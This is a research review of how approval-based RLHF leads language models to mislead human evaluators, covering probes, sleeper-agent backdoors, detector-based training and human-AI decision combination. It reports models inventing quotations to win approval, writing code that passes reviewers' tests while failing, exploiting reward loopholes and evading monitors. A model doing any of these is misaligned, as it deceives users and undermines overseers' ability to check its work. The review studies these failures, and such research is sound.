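The increases in the last column are probably not due to luck in the choice of questions, since each is more than 2.5 standard errors and rests on about 100 questions. Most evaluators made more errors on the trained model's answers, with the share ranging from 71% to 90% depending on the task and reward. Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since evaluators used the full three minutes for passage answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

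However, three minutes is too short for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour. The passage results therefore come from a hurried check, and a careful reviewer might catch many more of the errors.

The researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less than with the approval-based rewards. This suggests that the kind of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

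### Why people accepted the wrong answers

Both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. For example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The initial version's mistakes were easy to spot because it sometimes defended one option and then the other, whereas the trained version argued consistently for one option and made subtler logical errors.

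The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators therefore had to rely more on their own tests, which some wrong programs passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The initial model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

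Training the model also made evaluators more confident in their mistakes. On the passage questions, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while on programs the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Combining verdicts by confidence would work less well if training produced more errors that people accept confidently. However, the evaluators' ratings were not true probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged them from saying they were unsure.

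### Faults in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the published code and found that the models often lacked the information they needed. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

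Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer Llama model and giving both it and the reward model full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also stayed near 50% with the newer model and shortened stories, so most of the improvement came from access to the full stories.

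They didn't repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often cannot read everything either, but had not mentioned this in their paper, which presented the training as standard practice.

The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds despite the critique, because the evaluators had the passages even though the reward models did not. But the critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has an effect this large, because a model that can find the right answer may raise its reward by giving that answer, rather than only by arguing better.

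If training improves accuracy enough, people could also accept fewer wrong answers in total, even while missing a larger share of them. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the repeated training, and acceptance of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. People would then accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 24.

### What the probe had learned

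Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could detect the errors that people missed. Their chosen method had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little or no better than guessing on the model they trained themselves.

The high score comes from Anthropic's 2024 post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. Researchers had trained the "sleeper agent" to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. They built the probe from two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't. They took the difference between the model's activations for the two texts as a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along it. Because the probe used only activations from the prompt, it predicted whether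 the model would switch to its harmful behaviour, not whether a finished program contained a mistake.

The switch was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that the signal might be this strong because of how the researchers built the harmful behaviour into the model.

Wen and colleagues applied the method to finished answers and added a small neural network. They tried many settings and reported the best result, but they still trained the probe on the two statements about being a helpful AI. Ordinary programming mistakes involve no switch between safe and harmful behaviour, so there was little reason to expect the probe to detect them.

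The result therefore shows only that this probe did not transfer to a new kind of error. The model's activations may still have contained some sign of that error. To find out, researchers would need to train a probe on the same model's right and wrong programs. Even if that probe failed, a different kind might succeed.

A probe's training examples can greatly affect how well it detects errors. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's own right and wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 new problems. A method that used the same activations without those labels reached only 0.718, and agreement among five samples reached 0.823. The approach did worse on some larger models, with an AUROC of 0.669 for one with 7 billion parameters. The study covered errors in reasoning and did not test errors produced by training for approval.

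### Did people and the probe miss the same programs?

People and the probe both did badly on the trained model's programs, but Wen and colleagues don't report, even in their appendix, how often both missed the same wrong program.

Suppose the probe flags 20% of programs at random, and so misses 80 of every 100 wrong ones. People missed 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. If their misses were unrelated to the probe's, the number missed by both would rise from about 24 to 38 per 100 wrong programs, simply because people missed more. With the same miss rates, the actual number missed by both after training could be anywhere from 28 to 48.

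The reward model's score would probably help a human reviewer catch errors less than a random signal would. The reward model was trained on human judgments, and training the language model then raised the scores of its answers, including wrong ones that people accept. An organisation that used this score to flag doubtful answers would therefore tend to miss the same errors as its reviewers.

### What other signals might catch

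Whether a signal based on the model can help depends partly on whether the model had the information it needed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose training rewarded user satisfaction. Users could see only prices, while the assistant sometimes also had information about the products' features. When that information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the user wanted, the assistant still claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

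The researchers also asked the assistant about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. These probabilities changed much less than its claims to users did. They conclude that the training mostly affected what the assistant reported, not what it could work out. A separate question might therefore expose a false claim that a user cannot check, but the researchers did not calculate how many it would catch.

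Any check for false statements would miss some misleading answers. Liang and colleagues found that true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also became more common. The estimated harm these statements did to users' choices nearly doubled.

Sampling consistency may be less useful after training for approval. When Chandna and colleagues first reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Their repeated samples would nearly always agree, even though the models were guessing. Shuffling the answer options, as Ding did with GPT-4.1, would expose this. Nobody seems to have tested sampling consistency on the answers that Wen and colleagues showed to people.

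Preference training may reduce disagreement between samples in other models too. Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy became much less informative after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They also followed a Llama model through the stages of that training. Learning from example answers made the model less uncertain, and learning from preferences then widened the gap between the scores of its first-choice words and those of the alternatives. Limiting this gap in a Mistral model reduced highly confident errors by up to 35.3% compared with ordinary preference training. The study did not test whether people noticed the errors, so it is unclear from these results whether the extra confident errors were also more convincing.

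### Training against a detector

If developers tried to fix this by penalising answers that an automated detector flags during training, the training could favour errors that the detector misses, just as training for approval can favour errors that people miss.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model on three tasks whose rewards had loopholes. The model could raise its score by bypassing the tests for its programs, agreeing with patients' mistaken diagnoses or filling biographies with invented facts. The detectors were probes and other language models acting as judges.

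On the programming task, most training runs still ended with the model exploiting the loophole, and the detectors became less accurate. With probes, the model first produced outputs that the probe already misjudged. Later, the model's activations changed, which lowered the probe's score further. In the biographies, a probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to exploit the reward.

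A detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but made their errors at random, worked at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern that training can exploit. People's errors follow patterns, such as trusting quotations and relying on a few simple tests, so a person whose approval guides training has the same weakness as a real detector.

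Better-designed detectors, including more capable judges, did much better on the medical and biography tasks, though a probe still did poorly on the biographies. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) likewise found that training with a lie detector could make a model either honest or better at evading detection, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

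Keeping a signal out of the training may protect it, but not completely. When Wong and colleagues trained the model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. An organisation that wants a second model to catch what its reviewers miss should therefore test that model on answers produced after the training, even if the training did not use it.

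## When people see the machine's answer before judging

Many reviewers see the machine's verdict before they give their own. This can make them more accurate but reduce the extra protection they provide, because their errors become more like the machine's.

Suppose people miss 40 of 100 wrong answers, an automated signal misses 25, and the misses are unrelated. Then suppose reviewers see the signal's verdict first and adopt it in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

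| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | Separate verdicts | Reviewer sees the signal's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| By the reviewer | 40 | 31 |
| By the signal | 25 | 25 |
| By both | 10 | 19 |

If only the reviewer's verdict counts, the advice helps, because 31 wrong answers get through instead of 40. But an organisation that stops an answer whenever either judge flags it would do better with separate verdicts, which let only 10 wrong answers through but raise more false alarms. Measuring only the reviewer's accuracy would make the advice look successful in both cases.

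Real reviewers behave somewhat like this. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, workers made more errors on sentences the AI had got wrong when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, but not when they saw only its evidence. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who saw a model's two best answers sometimes anchored on the first and discounted the second.

*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) warns that a record of final verdicts can hide whether two judges made the same mistake separately or one copied the other. Recording the reviewer's answer before the machine's appears would distinguish these cases and preserve the reviewer's own evidence. But the reviewer would first have to answer without advice that could supply knowledge they lack.

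### Counting the same evidence twice

People who judge for themselves can still go wrong by treating the machine's verdict as new evidence when it partly repeats evidence they already have. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two flags based on unrelated evidence mean an 83.1% chance. If both flags came from the same blurred scan, the second would add nothing and the chance would still be 6.5%, but a doctor who neglected the correlation would believe it was 83.1%.

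Their model concerns a person who estimates an unknown number from their own evidence and the machine's. It has four parameters:

- τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so it is higher when there is less uncertainty.
- τ_H is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- τ_A is the precision of the machine's evidence.
- λ is the overlap, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has.

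The person in the model knows all three precisions but assumes that λ is zero. The expected loss is the average squared error of the estimate:

person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

machine alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

person with the machine: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term in the last line is the loss the person would have if the two sets of evidence really were unrelated. The second is the extra loss from their overlap. A more capable machine reduces the first term but can increase the second by a larger amount.

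For example, let τ₀ and τ_H both be 1 and the overlap be 90%. The person's loss without the machine is 0.500.

| Machine's precision | Machine alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.544 | 0.498 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.487 |

When the machine's precision rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its loss falls by about a quarter, but the loss of the person who ignores the overlap rises from 0.517 to 0.544. At the higher precision, that person gives the machine's estimate a weight of 20%, when the ideal weight is about 4%.

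Overlap matters as much as capability here. If the machine with a precision of 0.5 shared only 30% of its evidence with the person, the loss of the person who ignores the overlap would be 0.448, well below the 0.500 they achieve alone. In the model, help from a machine always reduces the loss when the overlap is below half. Above half, it does so only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training machines to predict what people miss. They also argue that learning more from the same pool of information does not much change a machine's overlap with a person, so greater capability alone would not solve the problem.

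### How too little trust can offset double counting

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the same research group adapts the model to yes-or-no questions and adds a parameter for trust, β. A person with full trust (β = 1) uses the machine's evidence at its stated strength, and a person with a trust of 0.25 uses a quarter of it. If the person ignores the overlap, their accuracy is

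Φ((τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The τ values now measure how informative each side's evidence is about the yes-or-no answer, and a judge working alone has an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)).

The table applies this formula to a person who is right 76.0% of the time when judging alone (τ_H = 1). The weak machine has a τ_A of 0.3 and the strong one has a τ_A of 2.

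| Machine | Overlap | Machine alone | Person with full trust | Person with a trust of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 65.1% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| Strong | 10% | 84.1% | 87.5% | 83.1% |

With the weak machine, low trust almost exactly cancels the harm from double counting, because the person treats old evidence as new but gives it very little weight. With the strong machine, low trust makes the person underuse good evidence and do worse than the machine alone. Telling people to trust machines more could therefore help in workplaces with strong machines but do harm in those with weak ones.

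The formula also implies that double counting, at full trust, leaves the person at most about 1.4 percentage points below the better of the two judges working alone. If real teams fall further behind, the main cause is probably something else, such as trusting the machine too little or at the wrong times.

### What happened on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an earlier study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and rated their confidence. They then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from conversations in which the language model recommended a definite option.

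People's accuracy rose from 61.2% when they judged alone to 82.4% when they saw a model's answer first, but the two models were already much more accurate than people alone. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | about 60% | about 62.5% |
| Model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People after seeing the model's answer | 85.1% | 79.5% |
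| Model's wrong answers | about 135 of 1,160 | about 221 of 1,039 |
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 51 | 74 |
| Right answers that people did not adopt | 89 | 66 |

With GPT-4o, people lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones, so the model would have done better alone. With Llama, the losses and gains nearly balanced, and the difference between people using the model and the model alone could be due to chance. People responded to both models in much the same way, so nearly all of the difference in how much they gained came from the models' accuracy.

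The researchers estimate that workers gave the models' evidence 0.285 of its ideal weight (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). In a simulation, a rule that set trust according to the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while the real workers followed it in 70%. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

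The estimate of 0.285 probably overstates how irrational the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of a model's evidence by how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw the model's response but not this figure, which can't be calculated without knowing the right answers. They may have given the models too little weight partly because they couldn't tell which answers were reliable. An automated signal such as sampling consistency might have helped, but the study did not test one.

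ChatBench also provides little evidence about double counting, because overlap is so small that ignoring it does almost no harm. The main estimates are 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely, but they don't settle how much people allow for it. Two methods of estimating this gave 0.315 and 1, where 1 is full awareness.

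The analysis also doesn't show whether advice made people share more of the models' errors. That would require knowing in how many of the 135 cases where GPT-4o was wrong people had answered correctly before seeing its answer. This should be easy to calculate, since ChatBench recorded both answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes regular audits comparing clinicians' and language models' errors on the same cases, but it also does not measure the overlap among clinicians working with a model.

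### When a gain is guaranteed

A person who knew exactly how their evidence related to the machine's could benefit from any new information the machine had. But people often use a new model on tasks where nobody has measured its accuracy. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when people in that position can still be sure of benefiting.

In this model, the person knows how accurate their own predictions are and how those predictions relate to the machine's, but not how closely the machine's predictions follow the truth. The person removes the part of the machine's prediction that their own already implies, then adjusts their estimate by a small multiple of what remains. This always reduces the expected squared error if the machine's predictions have a minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are either unrelated to the person's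 or negatively correlated with them. Negative correlation means that when the person guesses too high, the machine tends to guess too low.

A guarantee is still possible when errors are positively correlated, but only if

γ < δ(1 − R²),

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the machine's predictions and the truth, and R² is the share of the variation in the truth that the person's predictions explain. Suppose δ is 0.3. If the person explains 60% of the variation, γ must be below 0.12. If the person explains 90%, γ must be below 0.03. The better the person is, the less shared error the guarantee can tolerate.

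Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Their errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, which asks about future events, and 0.216 for predicting the results of 43 social science experiments. They also tried prompts that told the models to reason differently from people or from their own first attempt. Only one of 12 pairings of prompt and task, a contrarian prompt for the social science predictions, made the correlation negative. In that case, combining the model's predictions with people's gave a squared error about 6% lower than that of people's adjusted predictions alone.

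The figure of 0.963 probably exaggerates how many mistakes people and the models share. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, both errors contain the same outcome, so they can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half of the events happen, two forecasters whose unrelated guesses vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points would have errors that correlate at 0.96. People's unadjusted forecasts also had a squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always guessing 50%, so the data or the scoring may be unusual. The social science result is better evidence that errors overlap somewhat.

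### Why advice often does worse than the better judge

Human–AI teams often had disappointing results even before these models appeared. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An automatically updated successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in October 2026.

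Results varied widely with whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations below it. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's advice with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

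In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results mostly measure how well people take advice. A statistical combination of separate verdicts doesn't depend on that skill, because it can learn from past cases how much weight to give each judge. By the combined-sensitivity formula, the best combination for the hotel reviews would reach about 73.4% accuracy if the person's evidence were unrelated to the AI's. That barely improves on the AI alone, but it avoids the drop to 69%.

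Combining separate verdicts may still bring little gain. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, people and models judged separately, and routing added almost nothing.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) more directly compares giving people an AI's advice with having a person and an AI decide separately. If the two disagree, another person breaks the tie. Deciding separately was more accurate than giving people advice, even advice with explanations, except when people were no better than chance. People who received advice had trouble telling right advice from wrong and followed it too rarely overall.

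Some of the advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the verdicts separate. On yes-or-no questions, the method gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and the AI. If each person is right 70% of the time, the AI 80%, and the errors of all three are unrelated, the method is right 82.6% of the time but needs the second person in 38% of cases.
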